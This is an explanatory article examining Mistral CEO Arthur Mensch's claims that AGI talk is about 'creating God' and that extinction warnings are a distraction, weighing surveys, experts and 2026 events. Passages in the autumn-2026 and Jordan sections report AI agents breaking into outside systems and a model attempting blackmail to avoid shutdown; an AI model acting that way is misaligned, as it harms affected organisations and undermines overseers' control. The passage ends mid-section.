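# Arthur Mensch on AGI as "creating God" and existential risk as a distraction

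## What Mensch said, from the 2024 interview to 2026

Arthur Mensch (born 1992) is a French AI researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He disputes two ideas common among the heads of American AI companies: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming, and that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of AGI was really talk of creating God. In February 2026 he made a different claim, that most warnings of extreme AI risk were a distraction and that the danger to worry about was the influence a few companies could gain over how people think and vote.

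Mensch earned a doctorate in statistical methods for brain imaging and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in late 2020. He left in May 2023 to found Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. Mistral's best-known policy is to release models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and change a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Mensch and most reporters call this "open source", though the training data and code may stay private. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies he criticises most often, keep their leading models closed.

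AGI roughly means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which affects what Mensch can be taken to deny. Writing for Fortune, Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, described it as AI that performs tasks as well as humans or better. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *The future of AI*, his slides for a European financial-stability conference, used a stricter definition. He required at least human level on all cognitive tasks and kept a separate term, superintelligence, for systems superior to all humans. The New York Times profile of Mensch described AGI as the point at which computers overtake human cognition, with potentially dire consequences. Someone could reject the Times definition and still expect machines to do most office work. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes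 human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### The April 2024 interview

The New York Times published its profile, Liz Alderman's "Europe's A.I. 'Champion' Sets Sights on Tech Giants in U.S.", on 12 April 2024, when Mistral was about a year old. An abridged reprint in the Indian newspaper DT Next, "Europe's AI 'champion' eyes tech giants in US", has most of the interview but not its most famous lines, which are in Hogg's report of the same day.

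Hogg quotes Mensch as saying, "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God." Mensch added that he was "a strong atheist" and so did not believe in AGI, and that Silicon Valley's "very religious" fascination with it made him uncomfortable. His remarks are at least as much about the people who believe in AGI as about the technology, and the passages Hogg quotes include no forecast or technical argument. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, whose views he was contradicting, did make forecasts. That same week, Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 and smarter than all humans combined within five years. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and Mensch's former boss, thought AGI was only a few years off.

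Mensch made the accusation about motives in a different part of the conversation, about open models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that open release was dangerous because bad actors could use the models to spread disinformation or even to create destructive weapons. Mensch attributed such concerns to "a fear-mongering lobby" in which he included Google, Amazon and even Microsoft, which had bought a small stake in Mistral two months earlier. According to DT Next, he said these companies wanted to cement their dominance by persuading policymakers to pass rules that would squash their rivals, a practice usually called regulatory capture.

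In the 2024 interview, Mensch did accuse others of raising fears out of self-interest, but those fears were about misuse of downloadable models. He does not call existential risk a distraction in either Hogg's report or the reprint. The closest he came was to say that American AI giants posed a more imminent threat, one to cultures around the world. Their models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world", he said, and French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". This was part of his case for a European champion. He also argued that it "wasn't safe to trust" US companies to set the ground rules, and that Europe could not accept "a strategic dependency" on them.

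Although Mensch did not believe in AGI, he expected AI to change work quickly. He said its biggest risk was a workplace revolution that would eliminate some jobs and create others, and that people would need retraining "not in 10 years but more like in two". These views are in some tension if AGI is defined loosely, by how many tasks a system can do. They are more consistent if he was rejecting the all-surpassing machine that Musk predicted.

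Hogg pointed out that Mensch was also calling for light regulation in Europe, and that this might explain some of his readiness to dismiss the more worrying possibilities. The suspicion is fair, and Mensch holds the same one against his competitors. A month later, Mensch went further on open models. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he told TIME in May 2024. "I only see benefits." He wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use general-purpose models, not the models themselves.

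### From lost skills to control of information

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Mensch now named deskilling as AI's biggest risk. He said people who rely on AI too heavily grow lazy and lose abilities they used to have. This concern would apply to users of Mistral's products as much as to users of any other company's.

Mensch put more emphasis on power over information in January 2026, when he spoke to students at his old engineering school. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports him saying that Google had a 95% monopoly on how people reach information and that AI systems would take over that role. He put their power of influence at ten times that of social networks because people empathise with them, though the figure seems to be rhetorical and he gave no source for it. If two entities came to own the information portals,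 he said, they would have "excessive power to control thought", and democracy could not survive that.

The same talk is a better guide than the God remark to what Mensch thinks AI can and cannot do. He told the students that his generation of engineers had "more or less succeeded in commoditizing its own profession", since software now did much of the calculating, synthesising and programming they had trained for. But he said nobody yet knew how to build systems that understand humans, interact with the real world or grasp the physics of materials. He had founded Mistral in France partly because he did not fully share the "technosolutionism" of the western United States, meaning the belief that generative AI can solve all the world's problems. He said AI would not fix global warming and tended to make it worse. This is compatible with his 2024 position, although he was then objecting to a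 kind of faith rather than to inflated hopes.

### Where "distraction" comes from

Mensch spoke at the AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. He probably spoke on 19 February, the day *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026) reported the addresses of Narendra Modi and Emmanuel Macron. According to the summary in Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026), he warned against the concentration of AI power in a few corporations and urged countries to own and control their AI systems, presenting open models as the way to do it.

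On 20 February Le Monde and the radio station France Inter interviewed Mensch at the summit and asked about two of his American counterparts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because he thought "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a long essay in January on the risks of advanced systems, including their use to make biological weapons. "These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch replied, according to Le Monde's article, which a forum user reposted under its headline, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the real risk in the near future was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote", and that the tools for exerting it were in "the hands of the very people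 who are talking about extreme risks". He had already described assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, as potential instruments of thought control, and had warned of an "information oligopoly".

Mensch said of the scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, "Those extreme risks are still science fiction." He called the speeches about them "very deliberately crafted" diversions.

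Mensch qualified some of these claims. He called the warnings "mostly" tactics, described influence as the real risk "in the near future", and said the extreme risks are "still" fiction, which leaves open the possibility that they become real later. His claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the power of AI companies is about effects, so it could be tested without knowing what anyone intended. But he also said, without qualification, that the speakers were doing this on purpose. That is much harder to establish, and his only evidence was that the people giving the warnings also own the tools.

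He was also answering two different warnings at once. Altman was talking about machines that surpass people, the idea Mensch had mocked in 2024. Amodei's essay covered, among other things, people using AI to build biological weapons, a concern that doesn't require belief in a godlike machine. Calling the warnings "science fiction" answers the first, but it is less clear that it answers the second.

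### June and July 2026

In May 2026, Mensch told a French National Assembly commission of inquiry that he did not rule out a rise in unemployment, so the concern about jobs from 2024 remained. The French think tank Ifri then scheduled a public conversation between him and Geoffrey Hinton, *AI and Systemic Risks*, for 8 June. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has long predicted that AI will outsmart people.

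Two days after that date, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his attack on the "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear) of his American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation of the industry. In Mensch's view, they simply wanted to keep others from catching up, which would solidify monopolies. He had presented fear as a way to change the subject in New Delhi in February, but by June he was presenting it as a way to get particular laws passed. The June claim is close to what he had said about the "fear-mongering lobby" two years before. It is easier to check than the February one, because one can look at what a proposed law would demand of large and small developers.

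That month he also set out Mistral's plans in a series of social media posts, including plans for a new open-weight model that summer (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*). In July, on a Paris conference panel, RAISE Summit's *Who Controls AI?* (2026), he compared the AI economy to the energy sector and argued that states should think about security of supply, affordability and sustainability. On this view, open models let a country own and adapt technology it would otherwise rent.

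Mensch made a similar case to businesses, warning that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) covered his remarks for the technology site The Next Web, and Stan noted drily that the pitch led back to Mistral. The danger here is commercial, unlike the manipulation of elections, but Mensch's remedy is the one he had offered for culture, democracy and national sovereignty, which is to use open models, ideally European ones.

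### The autumn of 2026

Events in September 2026 challenged this position more than those of any earlier month. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) lists them. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, got into an Australian government website without permission. An Anthropic researcher resigned and said AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Amodei then urged the laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not met its own safety standards. In July, Anthropic had already described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into outside organisations' real systems.

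Mistral first responded with a company statement, which Reuters quoted on 18 September in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). The company said some incumbents were "using this moment to consolidate their market position" by pushing for regulation that would favour them. It also noted that the risks had been clear for months. These are Mistral's words, not Mensch's own, but the complaint that others had been slow to mention the risks suggests that the company did not consider them imaginary.

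On 29 September, Mensch told the American broadcaster CNBC that the US debate over safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said companies need systems that can contain AI agents because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that Mistral supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring their agents. Mistral had no plans to slow down. He described the American lead as "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to narrow it considerably.

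In early October Mistral launched its Large 4 model, and on 8 October Mensch told France Inter that the company was only a few months from catching up with the American giants. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported that he again played down apocalyptic risks. He also praised the new model for being able to run for hours. A customer cannot easily watch every step of a system that works that long by itself, which is presumably part of why he had begun to talk about containment when selling Mistral's products.

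Later that month, according to Constantin's *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026), he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on building frontier models, the most capable ones. On 13 November he took the same message to EU leaders, who heard from him and Hinton as they discussed how to balance Europe's AI ambitions against the technology's growing risks. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026), quoted him as asking for speed, money and coordination between member states. He said decisions in the next two years would shape the industry for ten.

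### What stayed the same and what changed

Mensch's accusation about motives hardly changed. In April 2024, June 2026 and September 2026, he or his company said that established American firms were using fear to win rules that would hold back their rivals. He listed Google, Microsoft and Amazon in 2024, but by 2026 his targets were mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies then asking most loudly for regulation. His remedy was still open models and a strong European supplier.

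His account of the main danger did change, from upheaval at work in 2024 to the loss of skills in 2025 and political influence in early 2026. These can all be real, and he never withdrew one when he took up the next. Still, someone who says that talk of extinction distracts from *the* real risk should have a reasonably steady view of what that risk is, and his changed about once a year. Concentration of power comes closest to linking these concerns, since it connects the cultural worry of 2024 with the votes and information portals of 2026. It does not cover deskilling, which could happen just as easily in a market with many suppliers.

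None of Mensch's 2026 remarks rely on the God comparison. By then he was arguing about who controls AI and who gains from the warnings, and readers can accept or reject those arguments whatever they think of AGI.

The biggest change is in how Mensch spoke about the systems' behaviour. In February he dismissed the extreme risks as science fiction and treated the people who raised them as changing the subject. In September he granted that agents do things their users do not expect and that companies need ways to contain them. He also accused his competitors of negligence, which only makes sense if there was something to be careful about. He can hold both positions without formal contradiction, because an agent that breaks into a website is very far from one that ends humanity, and he can treat the first as a problem for engineers and the second as fiction. But people who take existential risk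 seriously often start from the same observation, that capable systems with many tools act in ways nobody intended, and worry about what will happen as the systems get stronger. Mensch now accepts that observation, at least for today's agents, but disagrees about how serious the consequences could become.

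## The argument that AGI is a religious idea, and the replies

Written out in steps, the argument in Mensch's 2024 remark about AGI and God seems to be:

1. When people in Silicon Valley talk about AGI, they are really talking about creating God.
2. There is no God.
3. So there is no reason to believe in AGI.

As it stands, the argument is invalid, because it moves from how some people talk (step 1) to what machines will be able to do (step 3). Mensch would need a further premise, that AGI would have to be divine, and no common definition of AGI includes that. A system that did most intellectual work better than people would still run on electricity and make mistakes. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players years ago, and this did not require anyone to change their religious views. Atheism does not support the argument either, because it implies nothing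 about what engineers can build.

Mensch was talking to a reporter, though, and he may have meant something better than this. There are at least three stronger claims in the area, and different evidence bears on each:

- **A claim about the believers.** People in Silicon Valley believe in AGI for something like religious reasons. The relevant evidence is how they talk, where their ideas came from, and whether they change their minds when predictions fail.
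- **A claim about the word.** "AGI" is too vague to be a forecast of anything. This would be right if well-informed people could look at the same systems and disagree about whether they qualify.
- **A forecast.** Machines of this kind will not arrive, or not for a very long time. What matters here is what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing.

Only the forecast contradicts what Musk and Hassabis had said. Someone could accept both of the other claims and still expect machines to overtake people within a few years.

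### Religious language in Silicon Valley

Some people who build AI do talk about it in religious terms. Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church devoted to AI and told Wired in 2017 that what people were going to create would effectively be a god. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014. In a 1993 essay subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", after which machines would be beyond human understanding. Altman titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman cites both essays in his discussion of extinction claims in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

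So Mensch was not making this up, but these are a few remarks from a large industry. Critics of the industry also use this vocabulary. Pajot (2026), in *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, a briefing for Ifri, wrote of the "prophéties apocalyptiques" (apocalyptic prophecies) that spread in the summer of 2026. Critics' metaphors are weak evidence of what believers think.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more scholarly case in a paper, published the same month as Mensch's interview, on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the project of using technology to move beyond human limits) and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motivation for building AGI and have their roots in twentieth-century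 eugenics. Their main charge is the link to eugenics, and the resemblance to religion lies in the promise of a utopia that superintelligent machines would bring about.

One reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Kepler searched for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had arranged the heavens harmoniously, and he found them. A history like Gebru and Torres's is a good reason to check the believers' predictions more carefully, but it is not a substitute for checking them.

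This claim is also hard to combine with the one Mensch made later. Religious believers generally mean what they say, but by 2026 he was describing warnings about extreme risk as deliberate diversions, which suggests that the speakers don't believe them. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off much of that month's alarm, wrote that "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that if anything executives toned down their fears in public. This is one former employee's account of people he knew. If he is right, the marketing explanation looks less plausible, but the religious one is unaffected. A company could also employ both people who believe the warnings and people who use them tactically.

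### Whether "AGI" is too vague to forecast

There is good evidence for the claim about the word. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived, the newsletter Latent Space reported. Two months later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, asked whether Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI and answered "almost". He used a modest definition, under which AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he pointed out, most actual jobs.

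Surveys show the same thing. In 2023, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines able to fully automate every occupation, although these sound like nearly the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists this 69-year gap among the effects of wording.

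But vagueness is a problem for Mensch as well. If nobody knows what would count as AGI, then "I don't believe in AGI" is as unclear as "AGI is coming". It is fairly easy to avoid the problem by dropping the word and asking whether a system will be able to do some particular thing, such as prove a famous theorem or do a research assistant's job, and people have now tried both.

### The forecast and the results of 2026

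Mensch gave no date, so nothing so far could strictly refute him. But the results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the idea that human-level machine intelligence is a matter of faith. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In October OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts with new mathematical results. Klainerman cites Le Monde's article about the collection, whose headline quotes a mathematician as saying of OpenAI, "They have annihilated my field of research."

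A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came in November 2026. Experts had not confidently predicted this. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

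Ordinary office work has gone differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks its own staff do and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* how the group then widened the test to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

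Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% in the earlier round to 82% in about a month, so the models' failure to meet the standard may not last.

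Mollick found similar weaknesses. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors in it, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after he had pointed it out. He also had it plan a business, and would have been impressed if his MBA students had produced the same plan after a semester. He stopped before finding out whether it could run the business.

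How this affects Mensch's forecast depends on what he meant by AGI. In November 2026 no machine could do everything an employee does to an employee's standard, which fits the limits he described to students at École Polytechnique in January. But proving theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations is about as purely intellectual as work gets. If he meant that machines would stay below the best human minds wherever real originality is needed, his forecast now looks wrong in at least mathematics.

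### What AI researchers expect

The most detailed survey of researchers on both timelines and extinction is three years old. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran it in October 2023 and got answers from 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023)). The group had invited about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly 14% responded. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Because the forecast moved so much between surveys, it is a weak guide to timing.

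The survey asked about extinction in several ways. One version asked how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The wording also covers permanent disempowerment, so 5% is not the median researcher's probability of extinction alone.

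Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited but declined. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and some of them told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. People like him are missing from the results, which could push the figures up. Other researchers may have stayed away because they found the subject too grim or too silly, and nobody knows the combined effect. The result depends heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI existential risk put an adapted version of the question to their audience beforehand, the median answer was around 50%.

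Other surveys give Mensch's view more support. In a poll of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers for their views, and in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Neither result means that these researchers think AGI is impossible. Someone who doubts that scaling will be enough may still expect a new method to work.

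A group of 272 experts, consulted over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was more worried. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The threshold for catastrophe was rather low, since a financial loss of $100 billion was enough. The experts put both dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power among the five most severe sources of harm.

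In the newest survey, released in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This result can't be compared with the 5% from 2023 because it is about policy, and researchers might hold that view because they worry about jobs or misuse, not because they expect extinction.

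Some individuals gave much more alarming assessments that autumn. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Klainerman collected two numerical estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a time period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates come from people who chose to speak up during a public alarm, so they are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but they make it harder to say that people with technical knowledge don't take the idea seriously.

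### Bengio and Hinton on why AGI matters

Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, three months after Mensch's interview, responds to people who think AGI is impossible or very far off. Bengio writes that many of them rely on statements such as that AI "just" predicts the next word or will never be conscious, which he says conflate several questions. He argues that what matters for safety is what a system can do and what goals it pursues, and that its abilities and goals could make it dangerous even if it isn't conscious and doesn't think the way people do. He also argues that there is no scientific reason to think humans are as intelligent as anything can be, since computers already surpass them at many specialised tasks. In his view, someone who rules AGI out altogether has to rely on personal belief, which is almost exactly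 what Mensch says about people who expect AGI.

Bengio answers those who think AGI is possible but decades away by pointing out that most researchers, himself included, had not expected anything like ChatGPT for decades. Laws and treaties take years to put in place, so waiting until the date is certain would mean starting too late. He conceded that the chatbots of 2024 did not reason or plan as well as people, and guessed that a breakthrough might come from combining their knowledge with the planning ability of a system like AlphaGo. That gap closed within about two years, at least in mathematics.

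He also argues that AI would not need to match people at everything. If a system were as good as the best human researchers at AI research, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it to design better systems, which could then design even better ones. In 2024 this was mostly speculation. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current models' abilities make it seem plausible and AI companies are starting to pursue it. He adds that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out.

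Bengio's case is weakest on the burden of proof. He says that, with stakes this high, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. A critic could say that we would then have to take any sufficiently terrible scenario seriously, however weak the grounds for it. Bengio answers that the grounds aren't weak, because capabilities keep rising and nobody knows how to make a system smarter than people behave as intended. That seems right, though it supports taking precautions more than it supports any particular probability of disaster.

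Geoffrey Hinton is more willing to give a number. In July 2025 he agreed that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at about 20%, but said such figures were "all just gut feelings" (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025)). His interviewer raised the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, that language models are fundamentally limited because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. Hinton replied that they were improving in all those areas.

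Hinton's argument for why this is dangerous doesn't depend on any grand idea of AGI. A useful AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport. Gaining power and avoiding being switched off both help with almost any goal, so a capable agent would tend to seek them even if nobody had designed it to. As an early sign, Hinton pointed to a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. That happened in a staged test, and it is unclear how far such behaviour carries over to ordinary use. Hinton's record on dates is also poor. He predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and admits he was wrong by a factor of about three.

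On 1 June 2026 Fortune covered Hinton's view that AI systems are new beings that will soon be much smarter than us (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Ifri had announced that Hinton and Mensch would hold a dialogue a week later on how to anticipate, manage and mitigate AI's systemic risks internationally.

### Michael Jordan's case for Mensch's side

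Michael I. Jordan gave the best recent statement of a position like Mensch's in an interview published by Libération on 4 October 2026 (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is professor emeritus at Berkeley and now works at Inria, France's national computing research institute. Like Mensch, he describes superintelligence as science fiction. He is happy for people to discuss the idea, which he doesn't consider absurd, but he thinks it does real harm once it dominates public debate. In 2019 he objected even to the term "artificial intelligence". When that term was no longer enough, he says, people moved on to "AGI", and now to "superintelligence".

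Jordan also criticizes Hinton's reasoning, which Mensch has not done in his best-known remarks. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon. On this view, we could then make as many copies as we liked and combine what they learn, and the resulting exponential growth would lead to superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan says.

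This is too quick. In the 2025 interview, Hinton argued that identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and share the results, which people cannot do. That argument doesn't require a theory of the brain, and running many copies of a model at once is already routine. The step from there to runaway growth is doubtful, and Jordan may well be right to reject it, but in the interview he gives no reason why it fails. He also remarks that Hinton never created a company that offers real services, and that many of the young people raising the alarm are naive and not really engineers. Even if these remarks are true, they have no bearing on what AI will be able to do.

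In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cerf asked whether this was just "fear marketing" or something new, and Jordan said it was both, but above all bad engineering. He said OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted, whereas chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. Pajot likewise blames inadequate security settings at OpenAI. This argument is much better than the remark about God because it offers a rival explanation of an actual event, which investigators could check against what OpenAI did.

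But people who fear existential risk can accept the explanation. Bengio expects accidents partly because companies in a race will put profit and speed ahead of safety, so careless engineering at a leading laboratory is more or less what he predicted. He and Jordan disagree about whether ordinary engineering discipline would be enough for much more capable systems. The chemical engineers in Jordan's example know what makes a mixture explode, but Bengio complains that AI developers design only how a system learns and can't reliably tell what it has learned.

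## Tests of the distraction claim and measures of concentration

Michael Jordan thinks talk of superintelligence does harm once it dominates public debate, and Mensch agrees. When Mensch calls the warnings a distraction, he makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that talk of extinction makes people worry less about nearer harms, which experiments can test. The second is that it steers regulation in favour of large companies, which anyone can check against the bills. The third is that the companies do this on purpose, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect because the claim is about their motives.

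### Public concern about nearer harms

The complaint about distraction is older than Mensch's use of it. The editors of Nature, who were not selling a rival product, made it in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial.

The best test of the distraction claim so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich. It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about harms AI causes now or five about its benefits,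 and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

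The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings of nearer harms. These are the changes relative to the control group:

| Study | Rating of nearer harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (US) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 (US and UK) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 (US and UK) | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 (US) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
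| 3 (US) | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 (US) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 (US) | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will pass the threshold by luck.

Six of the seven estimates go against Mensch's claim, though only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of nearer harms, which is just short of statistical significance. That fall would be worrying if it held up, but the larger Study 3 found a small rise instead. The margin of error for that rise, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as big as the earlier one. The designs differed slightly, as people in Study 2 rated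 one randomly chosen statement of each kind and people in Study 3 rated all of them, but chance still seems the most likely explanation for the conflicting results.

So five headlines about extinction probably don't make people care less about bias or job losses. This doesn't refute Mensch, because the experiments measured opinions just after a single exposure, and he is talking about years of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could give every one an eight. And Hoes and Gilardi discuss nearer harms such as bias, misinformation and unemployment. Misinformation is close to Mensch's worry about votes, but the power of a few AI companies is a separate concern, and people might respond differently to it.

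The biggest gap is that the participants were members of the public. Lawmakers have limited hearings and funders have limited money, so extinction could crowd out other topics on their agendas even if voters stay worried about everything. Hoes allowed for this when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treated the question as open for agenda-setting, funding and regulation. It cited Hoes and Gilardi on one side and, on the other, an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

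There seems to be no good measure of what lawmakers pay attention to. As a very rough one, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point Congress had not yet passed a law on extreme risks that could have displaced a law on anything else.

Talk of extinction may also be poor at holding attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argued that such talk had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a company that wanted to divert the public would do better to choose another subject. But they wrote before the alarm of September 2026, when senators of both parties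 pressed for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others described the risks from advanced AI as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed it, as did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which usually work on consumer protection, children's issues and corporate power. The signatories wanted the government to set binding standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They also said that child safety in chatbots deserved Congress's attention. One letter can't show what the whole movement does, but in this case fear of extinction led people towards Mensch's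 worry about corporate power.

### Who gains from the proposed laws

Mensch's charge of regulatory capture can be checked by asking what each proposal would demand of large and small developers.

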